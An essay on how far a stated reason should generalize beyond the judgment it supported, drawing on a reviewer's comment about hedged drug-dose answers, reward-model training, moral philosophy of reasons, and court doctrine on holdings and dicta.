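# How far a stated reason should generalize beyond the judgment it justified

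## One judgment, one reason, and several possible scopes

People who judge a case often give a reason for their judgment. A court explains its ruling, an examiner writes a comment beside a mark, and a reviewer who compares two answers from a language model notes what made one better. Later, someone deciding a different case may consult that reason and must then work out whether it applies only to the original case or more widely, and if so, how widely.

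A *stated reason* consists of the considerations a person cites to support a particular judgment. The *learner* is the person, court or machine that must decide later cases in light of that reason. The *scope* of the reason is the set of cases in which it should count.

Suppose a user asks a language model what dose of a certain drug to give a child with poor kidney function, a question on which few trials exist. A reviewer sees two answers. Answer A gives a range and adds that the figure for such children is uncertain. Answer B gives a single number, with a long explanation and no sign of doubt. The reviewer prefers answer A "because it says what it is unsure of". That reason could have any of these scopes:

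- this pair of answers only
- questions about drug doses
- questions on which the evidence is weak, whatever their subject
- all questions

The original pair falls within all four scopes, so each would lead a learner to expect a preference for answer A. Rereading the comment will not distinguish the scopes, but later cases do. The table shows whether the reason counts in four of those cases.

| Later case | This pair only | Drug doses | Weak evidence | All questions |
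|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two answers again | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The standard adult dose of a common painkiller | no | yes | no | yes |
| The population of a Bronze Age town | no | no | yes | yes |
| "What is 7 times 8?" | no | no | no | yes |

A "no" means that the reason has no bearing on the case, not that admitting doubt counts against an answer. If one reply to the last question is "56" and another is "56, though I am not certain", the reviewer's comment favors the second reply only on the widest reading. On the other three readings it favors neither, and the first reply can be preferred because it is shorter.

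The drug-dose and weak-evidence scopes in the two middle rows overlap, but neither contains the other, so a learner who confuses them will generalize too far in some cases and not far enough in others. Scopes beyond these four are also possible, such as "questions where a mistake could hurt someone," which fits the original judgment just as well.

A reason can also count in favor of a choice without deciding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humor is a reason to tell it, the embarrassment is a reason not to, and what the speaker ought to do depends on whether one outweighs the other. So even a reviewer who wants doubt acknowledged everywhere can prefer a plain "56" to a tentative "54". The four scopes determine where an admission of doubt counts in an answer's favor.

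### Too far and not far enough

*Overgeneralization* is applying a reason outside its intended scope, and *undergeneralization* is failing to apply it somewhere within that scope. Both definitions depend on the intended scope, so we assume for now that the reviewer meant the reason to apply to questions where the evidence is weak.

A learner who took the comment to be about drug doses would then undergeneralize. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's AI models should behave and often why, contains a case where this would matter (OpenAI, 2025). A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The question isn't about a dose, so the learner would see no need for caution, but a confident guess could lead the user to take the wrong medicine. OpenAI classes the reply that the pill looks like ibuprofen as a violation and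 wants the model to say that the label is hard to read and ask for the name of the medication.

Confident mistakes of this sort are common. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, though words like "likely" did not count as hedges. Removing the detail raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, yet the share of wrong answers that were hedged stayed similar, at 22.3% for the full questions and 27.3% for the incomplete ones. The models therefore made many unflagged errors that a reason like the reviewer's could help correct, but the study cannot show a learner reading that reason too narrowly, because none of the models had been given the reviewer's comment.

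A learner who took the comment to cover all questions would make the opposite mistake and reward "56, though I am not certain". That hedge wastes a little of the reader's time and, worse, weakens later warnings, because a person who has seen doubt attached to 7 times 8 has little reason to stop when the same words appear beside a dose. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes an answer better only when it is wrong, which is a fair argument for tying the reviewer's reason to the strength of the evidence. OpenAI's rule of thumb is slightly different, in that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does.

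Excess hedging also occurs in practice. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning models, or training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to express their uncertainty. The fine-tuned models matched their wording to their actual confidence better than the originals did. But for two of the methods, the largest drops came on questions where the model had high confidence, and one of these methods produced answers that were less decisive than they should have been.

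Neither of the two errors seems to be always the safer one to risk. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that answers questions from a table of 159 cancer-trial records and turns corrections into rules for later use. Corrections on 299 questions raised its score on 1,201 other questions from 77.9% to 84.9%. (The score, F1, combines the share of the right values that the system found with the share of its values that were right.) There would have been no such gain if each correction had fixed only the answer it was attached to. On 17 questions about one group of cancer drugs, however, the system reused a rule from a neighboring family of questions, and the score fell from 100% to 5.9%. The researchers simulated the corrections from reference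 answers, and a corrected value is not a reason in anyone's words, so the parallel with the drug-dose reviewer is loose. Still, the average gain alone would not have revealed the near-total failure in one small family of questions.

### Cause, justification and commitment

"Why did the reviewer prefer answer A?" can be a question about what caused the judgment, what would justify it, or what the reviewer meant to commit to by writing the comment. People often switch between these questions, and the answers can differ.

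The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the reasons that favor an action from those that move a person to do it, and both from facts that merely explain it. For example, a corrupt finance minister may have a good reason to introduce a sugar tax, because it will reduce child obesity, but introduce it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. Anyone who relied on the good reason to predict her next decision would probably get it wrong.

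A sincerely stated reason may still fail to justify a judgment. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful, but the reason he would cite is false. The reviewer could make a similar, less serious mistake by taking the caveat in answer A for a considered admission of doubt when it is a stock disclaimer that the model attaches to every medical reply. The comment would then be an honest account of what moved the reviewer, but it would not justify the preference.

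Commitment is a separate question from cause and justification. A reviewer on a medical panel may respond to the admission of doubt, be right to do so, and still intend her comment only for medicine, since nobody asked about arithmetic. If she later prefers a plain "56" to a hedged one, whether she has contradicted herself depends on what she committed to the first time. (Courts have a formal version of this problem, since an earlier court's holding binds later courts but its other statements, called dicta, do not.) Which of the three questions matters most depends on the learner's job. Someone predicting the reviewer's next choice needs to know what caused the first one, while someone carrying out her instructions needs to know what she committed to, even where a better-justified rule is available.

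### What the comment leaves out

Answer A was also shorter than answer B, but the reviewer did not mention this. Length may have played no part in the judgment, or it may have been the main reason for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one labeler who prefers a longer response because it appears more helpful and another who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. But a person can have two reasons available and act on only one, so the fact that answer A was shorter does not show that length mattered to the reviewer.

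To find out, a researcher can change one feature at a time. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) does this with automatic scoring systems. It takes a feature that supposedly explains why one answer outscored another, adds it to the losing answer to see whether the score rises, and removes it from the winning answer to see whether the score falls. For the drug-dose pair, a researcher would delete the admission of doubt from answer A and insert one in answer B, without changing either answer's length. Plausible explanations often fail this test. Of the explanations from the best explainer trained in the paper, 48% passed in both directions.

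A comment can also leave out the background that makes the reason a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that "I won't have time later" is a reason to vacuum this morning only if the house needs vacuuming today. The reviewer was plausibly also assuming that the evidence on this dose is weak. The full reason would then be "the evidence is weak and the answer admits it", which doesn't apply to 7 times 8. If the reviewer left out this assumption, the stated reason is sound but has a narrower scope than its wording suggests, whereas if length was the real cause, the stated reason is the wrong thing to generalize from.

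### When the learner is a machine

Machines often get less to work with than the reviewer's comment. A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to score how good an output or behavior is, and developers use its scores to train language models. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the scores r(A) and r(B) give the probability that a reviewer prefers answer A:

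P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers score higher, but the formula has no term for why the reviewer preferred them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the model receives only the result of the comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model has to infer a scoring rule from many such results. For the drug-dose pair, the rule could reward admitting doubt, giving a range, or just being brief.

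*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined what five reward models had learned. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy in choosing correct answers dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. An older model favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized long answers, sometimes so strongly that a concise wrong answer beat a correct one. This is much like overgeneralization, in that a sensible correction ("longer is not better") became a bias toward short answers. It also makes any single score harder to interpret. Answer A is both hedged and short, so one of these newer models might rank it first because it is short, despite the hedge, and agreement with the reviewer on this pair would not show that the model had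 learned the reviewer's reason.

A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as answers that admit doubt and answers that do not. A case is *out-of-distribution* when it differs in kind from the training cases. For example, "what is 7 times 8?" is out-of-distribution for a reward model whose training comparisons were all medical. The four scopes could fit that model's training data equally well and still give different results on this question.

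### Kinds of evidence about scope

Philosophers can examine whether giving a reason in one case commits a person to a rule for others, and what follows if it does, but philosophical argument cannot show how often reviewers intend their comments as rules. Courts have a long record of disputes over how far a reason extends, since a party who would lose if an earlier reason applied has an incentive to argue that it does not. However, legal rules about precedent also serve ends such as predictability, which may matter much less to someone reviewing answers about drugs.

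Formal models have assumptions precise enough that readers can check what follows from them, and some assign probabilities to rival scopes. The models' conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Experiments can measure what speakers mean by the reasons they give and how listeners interpret them, at least for the tasks and participants studied.

Researchers can count errors most directly in experiments with classifiers, reward models and language models, because they can choose the reason, the training cases and the later cases. Someone has to decide the intended scope beforehand to establish which results count as errors. A single result can also be ambiguous. A model that gives no credit for hedging on an arithmetic question may have learned the right scope, or it may never have learned the reason. Researchers have to test it on questions with weak evidence as well to find out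 which.

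## Whether a reason commits the speaker to a general rule

Philosophers disagree about whether giving a reason in one case commits a person in other cases. Most of the debate concerns moral judgments, such as whether someone ought to keep a promise. Generalists hold that moral thought depends on principles, and particularists deny this. But both sides rely on claims about how reasons work, and those claims apply equally well to a reviewer's comment on a medical answer.

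### The case for generality

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are *universalizable*. Anyone who makes one must be ready to make the same judgment about every case that is alike in the relevant respects, whoever the people in it happen to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts his example of a chain of debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. The argument runs as follows:

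1. B says "I ought to put A into prison", since nothing else will recover the debt.
2. The judgment cannot rest on who A and B are, so B has accepted a principle such as "if this is the only way to recover a debt, the creditor should imprison the debtor".
3. B is a debtor too, so the same principle tells C to imprison B.
4. On Hare's account, a person who sincerely says that something ought to happen wants it to happen. B probably does not want to go to prison, and so must either withdraw the judgment or find a relevant difference between the two debts.

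B could escape by saying only "I will put A into prison", stating a decision without claiming that it is right. Even if B owed nobody anything, the principle would still cover what should happen if B were ever in A's position.

Hare distinguished universal rules from general ones. A rule is universal if it names no individuals, and it is general to the degree that it covers a broad class of cases. "Always tell the truth", "always give true evidence" and "always give true evidence on oath" are all universal, but each is less general than the one before. If we extend Hare's universalizability requirement to the drug-dose reviewer, she must judge an exactly similar pair of answers the same way tomorrow, and she cannot favor answer A merely because it is that particular answer. But a rule about drug doses, a rule about weak evidence and a rule about all questions can each be universal, so the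 requirement cannot help a learner choose among them.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued for a stronger commitment in his article "Giving Reasons" (1995) and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He starts by observing that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one on other days with that forecast. A physician who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe one to other patients with high cholesterol, although other reasons may outweigh it.

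Schauer then argues that giving a reason creates a commitment. Suppose someone tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend may ask him to support another charity that does the same. The donor can refuse, perhaps because the charities differ in some other way or because he has run out of money, but he has to explain why. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since other people reasonably rely on both. The commitment is presumptive, meaning that it holds unless the speaker can show why the new case is different.

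People also give reasons for their reasons, and each step widens the commitment. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives. Its reason applied to all laws of that type, and it supported that reason by arguing that such laws restricted privacy. Lawyers could then appeal to privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. Similarly, if the drug-dose reviewer added that admitting doubt matters "because parents act on these answers", she would also be giving a reason to favor answers that warn about side effects.

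The comparison with promising fits courts better than it fits reviewers. A court knows that lawyers will read its opinion and plan around it, whereas a reviewer filling in a comment box may not know that anyone will apply her words to a different question. Even a judge can give a reason without laying down a rule. Stevens (2020), in *Setting precedents without making norms?*, agrees that judges should state the reasons for their decisions, but argues that they may sometimes help the law develop better by not formulating a definite general norm.

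### Dancy's holism

Particularists would notice a gap in the umbrella example. Rain is a reason for a man to carry an umbrella only if he is going out, and he would hardly think to mention that condition.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, built a general view on cases like this. According to his *holism* about reasons, a consideration that favors an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to her, but then you learn that she stole it. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, gives the usual verdict that returning a stolen item to the thief would be wrong. Dancy goes further and holds that having borrowed the book is now no reason at all to return it to her. In the case of the funny but embarrassing joke, by contrast, the humor still counts for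 something.

A reason that supports a judgment in one case can also count against it in another. Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, gives an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

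Holists need terms for the background facts that affect whether a consideration counts as a reason, and how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates most of these terms with the example of a funny remark. A receptive audience enables the humor to be a reason for making the remark, offensiveness can defeat that reason, and an unduly somber mood can strengthen it. The table applies the terms to the reviewer's reason for preferring answer A, which is that the answer admits doubt.

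| Term | Effect on a reason | Possible example for the drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | lets the consideration count as a reason | the evidence on this dose is weak |
| Disabler (or defeater) | stops it from counting | the caveat is a stock disclaimer that appears in every medical reply |
| Intensifier | makes it count for more | a wrong dose could seriously harm the child |
| Attenuator | makes it count for less | a pharmacist will check the dose first |

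An enabler allows something else to be a reason but is not a reason itself. In Dancy's example, having made a promise is a reason to keep it, and the absence of duress only allows the promise to be a reason. The weak evidence about the dose works the same way. It makes an admission of doubt worth having, but it cannot favor answer A over answer B, because the evidence is the same for both.

This makes a reason's wording weaker evidence of how broadly the reason applies. A speaker may name what favored her choice and leave out what enabled it without being careless. Dancy, for example, reads "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it" as a statement that this act is wrong and of what makes it wrong, rather than as a shortened argument with the hidden premise that stealing is always wrong.

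Dancy presented holism partly as an answer to Hare. He took Hare to imply that a reason in one case must be a reason for the same side in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading of Hare is open to objection. If universalizability requires the same judgment only in cases that are alike in all relevant respects, Dancy can accept it, because a theft from a library is a relevant difference.

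### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. They conclude that the factor matters in general if the verdict changes, and that it never matters if the verdict stays the same. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan rejected the assumption behind these inferences, that each factor adds a fixed amount to the total regardless of what else is present.

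A small calculation shows the problem. Let *d* be 1 if an answer admits doubt and 0 if it does not. Let *w* measure how weak the evidence is, from 0 to 1, and let *s* stand for everything else that makes the answer good or bad. Here are two ways to score an answer:

- Additive: V = 2.7*d* + *s*
- Interactive: V = 3*dw* + *s*

Suppose the evidence on the child's dose is weak, with *w* = 0.9. Removing the admission of doubt from answer A then lowers its score by 2.7 on either formula, so we cannot tell from this comparison which formula the reviewer is using. For 7 times 8, where *w* = 0, the additive formula still adds 2.7 points for doubt, while the interactive one adds none. A careful test on one pair of answers can therefore establish that a reason mattered there without showing what it contributes elsewhere.

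But the interactive formula is itself a general rule. It applies to every question without exception, even though the value of admitting doubt varies from case to case. Kagan's objection defeats the assumption that a factor always contributes the same amount, but it leaves open whether some more complicated rule is correct.

A particularist could reply that no finite formula captures how reasons combine. Selim Berker has argued that it then becomes hard to explain what "counting in favor" of an act means, because there is no statable way to get from the reasons to a verdict. But a particularist who accepts such a formula seems to have accepted principles.

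### Principles that allow for exceptions

One way to defend principles is to include the enablers in the reason. The reason to keep a promise becomes "I promised, the act is not immoral, and nobody forced me". Dancy objects that this longer statement guarantees that it contains a reason, but is no longer a reason itself. He may be right about what counts as a reason, but a learner trying to find a reason's scope can largely ignore the dispute, because "the answer admits doubt and the evidence is weak" picks out the same cases whether the weak evidence is part of the reason or an enabler.

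Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen make a more damaging reply. They accept for the sake of argument that reasons vary with context, but point out that the variation could still follow a pattern that people can write down. McKeever and Ridge read Kant as describing such a pattern, in which the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor if the happiness is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". That doesn't seem to follow. Suppose goodness is pleasure without malice. Pleasure would then count in some cases and not in others, as holism allows, and the principle explaining this would not be an accident.

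McKeever and Ridge also offer a positive argument. Some people judge new moral cases reliably, which would be hard to explain if there were no limit to the considerations that could matter or to the ways context could alter them. They conclude that both the considerations and the ways context alters them must be finite in number and work in regular ways. Critics reply that people know plenty in other areas without principles, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in a completely unfamiliar situation. Reliable judgment is some evidence of a pattern, though it need not be one that anybody can state in full.

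Väyrynen's *hedged principles* include a condition that refers to what makes the feature matter, so they don't need a complete list of exceptions. The reviewer's principle might be "admitting doubt counts in favor of an answer when it helps the reader judge how far to rely on it". This explains why a stock disclaimer doesn't count in an answer's favor, even if nobody thought of stock disclaimers when writing the principle. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly propose that moral generalizations hold under normal or privileged conditions. For example, lying is wrong, but not in a game where deception is part of the fun. A hedge can be empty, however, as in "admitting doubt counts in favor except when it doesn't", which fits every possible set of judgments. A useful hedge has to exclude some cases for a reason that a learner could recognize before seeing the reviewer's verdict.

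Holism, if true, rules out the claim that a given consideration must count the same way in every possible case. It allows hedged principles, and even exceptionless ones, provided that they include the relevant conditions. Because holism is a claim about what is possible, a particular reason might still count the same way in every case a learner ever meets. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a middle view on which some considerations count in favor in one case and against in another, and others always count the same way.

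The examples that support holism are also open to some doubt. Fogal argues in *Reasons, Reason, and Context* that what people are willing to call "a reason" depends on the context in which they speak, and that this undermines the main argument for particularism. If he is right, some of the variation Dancy finds in reasons may come from how we talk about them.

### What each view tells a learner to do

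A learner who follows Schauer starts from the reviewer's words. "Because it says what it is unsure of" mentions neither medicine nor weak evidence, so the learner presumes that the reason applies to all questions and needs grounds for setting that presumption aside. The learner has obvious grounds for 7 times 8, where there is nothing to be unsure about, and also for the standard adult dose of a common painkiller, which is well established. But the population of a Bronze Age town is uncertain in much the same way as the child's dose, so the reason applies there.

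Dancy would have the learner start from the new case. He recommends thinking "this feature mattered there, and so it might well matter here", and then checking whether it does. A perceptive learner would reach the same three results this way, but a less perceptive one would make different mistakes depending on the method. A learner who follows Schauer but misses a relevant difference will overgeneralize and reward "56, though I am not certain", while one who follows Dancy but doesn't see why doubt matters in archaeology will undergeneralize and give the cautious answer no credit.

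Generalists and particularists also differ over how a learner must justify treating similar cases differently. A generalist may demand a principle that separates the child's dose from the painkiller, while a particularist may accept a reason specific to the case, such as that the painkiller has been studied far more. The particularist's standard is easier to abuse. Any two cases differ in some way, so a learner who dislikes the reviewer's reason can always find an excuse not to apply it. Dancy recognizes this worry about special pleading and answers that the learner should look harder at the case. That is sound advice for an honest learner, but Schauer's presumption makes it easier for others to hold a dishonest one to account. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a more basic problem with artificial agents trained on rewards, whose only justification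 for a decision is that it maximized the reward.

Philosophical argument can show that the reviewer's reason commits her to treating an exactly similar pair of answers alike. It can also show that if she ignores an admission of doubt on another question where the evidence is weak, it is fair to ask her why. It cannot show whether she meant her reason to cover only drug doses or any question where the evidence is weak, since both scopes are universal, broader than her original decision and compatible with holism. She may not know herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in discussing Hare, that a speaker may have only a vague notion of the feature her judgment rests on. The reviewer might not have to decide until somebody asks her about the Bronze Age town.

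## How courts decide which of their reasons bind later cases

If somebody asks the reviewer about the Bronze Age town, she can say what she had in mind, but judges often have to apply a reason that another judge gave decades earlier, with only the written opinion to go on. Lawyers have long argued about how much of such an opinion later judges must follow.

### Precedent, holding and dictum

A *precedent* is an earlier decision that guides or binds a court in a later case. In the United States, lower courts must follow the courts above them, and appeals courts usually follow their own past decisions, even ones the current judges think were mistaken. This makes rulings easier to predict and gives people with similar disputes similar treatment.

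The *holding* of an earlier opinion binds judges, but a *dictum* in it does not. The Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* (2025) compares a holding to a boss's command and a dictum to a boss's suggestion, which may be unwise to ignore but can be ignored without insubordination. A judge who dislikes an earlier statement can therefore call it a dictum. She can also overrule the earlier case, if her court has that power, or *distinguish* it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way.

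*The Holding-Dictum Spectrum* (Michaels, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case about whether a man may drive his car in a park. The court rules against him, explaining, "No vehicles are allowed in the park," and adds that grills are not allowed either. The remark about grills is plainly a dictum, because nobody had asked about grills. The sentence about vehicles is harder to classify. It was the court's reason for keeping the car out, but it also covers bicycles, ambulances and wheelchairs, which the court did not need to address. If a woman in a wheelchair later asks to enter, and everyone agrees that a wheelchair is a vehicle, a court must decide whether the first court's rule keeps her out.

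### Three tests for a holding

Most American courts would ask whether the statement was *necessary* to the outcome. Applied strictly, this test would make almost nothing binding. To decide the first case, the court needed only to say that this car may not enter this park, which is too narrow to guide anyone in later cases. Since a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports, courts that want precedents to matter have to interpret "necessary" loosely.

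Courts have relaxed in several ways the requirement that a binding reason be necessary to the judgment. Tyler, in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, finds four meanings of "necessary" in recent Supreme Court opinions alone, and the justices sometimes disagree about which one applies. In a 2012 case on health insurance, Chief Justice Roberts concluded that Congress could not use its power over interstate commerce to make people buy insurance, but he upheld the requirement as a tax. Justice Ginsburg objected that the discussion of commerce was unnecessary because it had made no difference to the outcome. Roberts replied that it was a necessary step in his reasoning, because he had reached the tax question only after the commerce argument failed.

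Eugene Wambaugh's *inversion test*, from his book *The Study of Cases* (1894), gives Ginsburg's meaning a procedure:

1. Take a statement of law from the opinion.
2. Reverse its meaning.
3. Ask whether the court would still have reached the same result. If so, the statement is a dictum, and if not, it is a holding.

The test works well for the grills, because the car would still have been kept out if the court had said that grills were allowed. But suppose the man drove in at midnight, and the court ruled against him both because cars are vehicles and because the park closes at dusk. Reversing either reason would leave the other to support the result, so under the test neither is a holding and neither binds later courts. Courts usually avoid this conclusion by treating both reasons as binding, as the Daily Journal explains, though a California court in 2023 dismissed a second reason in an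 earlier case as an "alternative rationale".

There is also more than one way to reverse a broad statement. The opposite of "no vehicles are allowed" could be "all vehicles are allowed", which would let the car in and make the statement a holding. It could also be "some vehicles are allowed", which might still keep the car out, making the statement dictum. The inversion test can separate the statement about vehicles from the one about grills, but it can't be used to decide whether the vehicle rule extends to wheelchairs.

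In 1930, Arthur Goodhart proposed that a later court find the holding by joining the facts the first judge treated as material to the outcome. If the material facts were X and Y and the outcome was Z, the holding is "if X and Y, then Z". This prevents a judge from binding others with a sweeping remark, but people can describe the same fact in many ways. The holding covers a wheelchair if the material fact was that a man had a vehicle, but not if it was that he had a car.

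Michaels shows how many descriptions one ruling can support. In his invented case, a Great Dane called Slobber, off its leash and playing fetch, ruins a family's picnic. The court bans Slobber from playing fetch in the park and states that dogs are not allowed there. Its opinion could support any of these rules, from the narrowest to the broadest:

- Slobber may not play fetch in the park.
- Great Danes may not play fetch there.
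- Large dogs may not play fetch there.
- No dog may play fetch there.
- No dog may be off its leash there.
- No dog may enter.

Only the last rule would exclude a blind visitor's guide dog, which stays on a leash and does not play fetch.

If a later court may choose its own description of the facts, it can also discard the first court's reason. Tyler imagines a court that overturns a tricycle rider's conviction because human-powered objects are not vehicles. A second court could convict a bicycle rider by saying that the tricycle was exempt because it was slow. The second court could claim to have respected the first result, since the tricycle rider would still go free, but it would have replaced the reason. Something similar happened in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The Supreme Court had ruled in 1935 that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss certain commissioners because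 their duties were not purely executive. In *Morrison*, it upheld such limits for a prosecutor whose duties were executive. It asked instead whether the limits stopped the president from doing his job, and noted that the 1935 case would have come out the same way under this test.

### The wheelchair case

Michaels would place "no vehicles" on a spectrum instead of classifying it as a holding or a dictum. On this spectrum, a statement that formed part of the court's reasoning has less force the broader it is. Asides, like the one about grills, have no force.

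The wheelchair court would then start with a weak reason to apply the rule as written. It would ask why the first court wanted vehicles out, and would probably find that concerns about danger and noise hardly apply to wheelchairs. It would also consider that some people cannot visit the park without one, an issue the first court never faced. The court could then easily justify an exception for mobility aids. A motorcycle would stay out, since every concern about cars applies to it. The earlier statement could make a difference for bicycles, which are quiet but can still injure people. A judge who was otherwise undecided might follow the rule because a court had laid it down.

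This describes how sensible judges decide more accurately than the all-or-nothing tests do, but it makes the law somewhat less predictable, because a cyclist cannot know in advance how much force the rule will have. We also cannot always rank rules by breadth. A rule about drug doses and a rule about weak evidence each cover cases that the other does not, so the spectrum does not help us choose between them when interpreting the drug-dose reviewer's comment.

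### What American courts do in practice

The Supreme Court can in principle ignore its own dicta. In 2013 it said that having once called a tomato a vegetable in a dictum did not bind it to deny forever that a tomato is a fruit. Yet *The Scope of Precedent* (Kozel, 2014) finds that the justices commonly defer to broad rationales, detailed instructions and general frameworks in earlier opinions, much of which would be dicta under the classic distinction between holdings and dicta. For example, later courts have deferred to the detailed instructions in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) on the warnings police must give suspects before questioning them. Many lower courts also openly follow the Supreme Court's dicta. Kozel quotes the legal scholars David Klein and Neal Devins, who concluded that lower courts often mention the distinction but "hardly ever invoke it in consequential ways".

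Kozel thinks the labels "holding" and "dicta" hide a disagreement about the role of judges. People who want the Supreme Court to manage the lower courts have grounds to read its reasons broadly, and those who want strict limits on judicial lawmaking have grounds to read them narrowly. He argues from example cases, which show that courts do read reasons broadly but not how often.

Tyler counted cases in a court that changed its definition of a holding. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, used the necessity test until 2001. One of its judges told him that colleagues had tended to read a case's holding broadly when they liked the law in it and to call the same material dicta when they did not. In *United States v. Johnson* (2001), four judges proposed that a ruling should bind if it resolved an issue relevant to the case "after reasoned consideration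 in a published opinion", whether or not the outcome depended on it. A majority adopted this definition in 2005. The 2005 case concerned a two-part legal test from a 1986 opinion. The man in the 1986 case had failed the first part, so the court's account of the second part had not affected the outcome, but the majority ruled that it was binding.

To see whether judges behaved differently afterward, Tyler searched the court's published opinions from 1993 to 2013 for words such as "dicta". The search returned 1,512 cases, of which 408 involved a request to defer to one of the court's own precedents. He and two law students sorted the 408 by whether the court followed the earlier statement, rejected it as a dictum, or distinguished the earlier case on its facts. They disagreed at first about 16% of the cases and settled those on a second reading.

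The share of cases in which the Ninth Circuit followed the earlier statement began to rise in 2002. The predicted chance of following was 19 percentage points higher after *Johnson*, with the judges' political leanings held constant. Tyler found no significant change in two other appeals courts that kept the necessity test, based on 314 cases from one and 275 from the other. The Ninth Circuit's judges also became slightly more likely to distinguish earlier cases, which suggests that some of them found another way to avoid statements they disliked. One of the 16 judges he interviewed said that, for this reason, the new definition had not really constrained her.

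Tyler does not claim that the new definition caused the change, because the judges who adopted it also decided many of the cases, and a growing respect for precedent could explain both the adoption and the change. His search could also have affected the result, since the later sample may contain a different mix of cases if the new definition changed which disputes judges discussed in terms of "dicta". A higher rate of following shows only that judges applied earlier reasons more often, and some of those extra applications may have been overgeneralizations.

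Several of the judges worried that the definition, which makes everything a court deliberately resolves binding, would give ambitious judges an incentive to resolve more than a case requires. But one judge said it made her more cautious, because nobody could later dismiss her words as dicta.

### A disputed holding in *Andrew v. White*

Whether a court's statement is labeled holding or dicta can matter a great deal to the people involved. An Oklahoma jury convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband and sentenced her to death. Prosecutors presented evidence about her past affairs, clothes and underwear, and the state later conceded that much of it was irrelevant. She argued in federal court that this evidence made her trial unfair. To win, she had to show that the Oklahoma court had unreasonably applied "clearly established Federal law", which includes the Supreme Court's holdings but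 not its dicta.

Andrew relied on *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), which lifted a ban on telling juries in death penalty cases how a murder had harmed the victim's family. The Supreme Court reasoned in part that defendants did not need a complete ban, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process would still protect them from evidence so prejudicial that it made a trial fundamentally unfair. A federal appeals court dismissed this statement as a "pronouncement" and held that *Payne* had settled only the question of the ban.

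In *Andrew v. White* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that conclusion. The unsigned majority opinion stated that a principle the Court relies on to decide a case is a holding. The justices in *Payne* had removed one protection partly because another remained, so the majority considered the remaining protection "indispensable" to the decision. The majority added that the appeals court was wrong if it thought it had to limit *Payne* to its facts.

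Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, called the statement a one-sentence aside and accused the majority of reading precedent at too high a level of generality. *Payne* concerned evidence about victims at sentencing, whereas Andrew objected to a different kind of evidence, much of it from the guilt stage of her trial. Thomas also pointed out that the Court had not applied the protection in *Payne*, because the evidence there was legitimate.

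The inversion test does not settle this dispute. If the justices in *Payne* had believed that due process offered no protection, they might have kept the ban, or they might have lifted it anyway because such evidence usually serves a proper purpose. The phrase "in part because" is consistent with either. The Court treated the safeguard in *Andrew* as a holding, but in 2013 it had treated a similar reassurance from an earlier decision as dictum. That decision had allowed private arbitrators to hear certain antitrust claims so long as people could still effectively enforce their rights there. In *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the majority called this condition dictum, over Justice Kagan's objection that it had been essential to the earlier decision.

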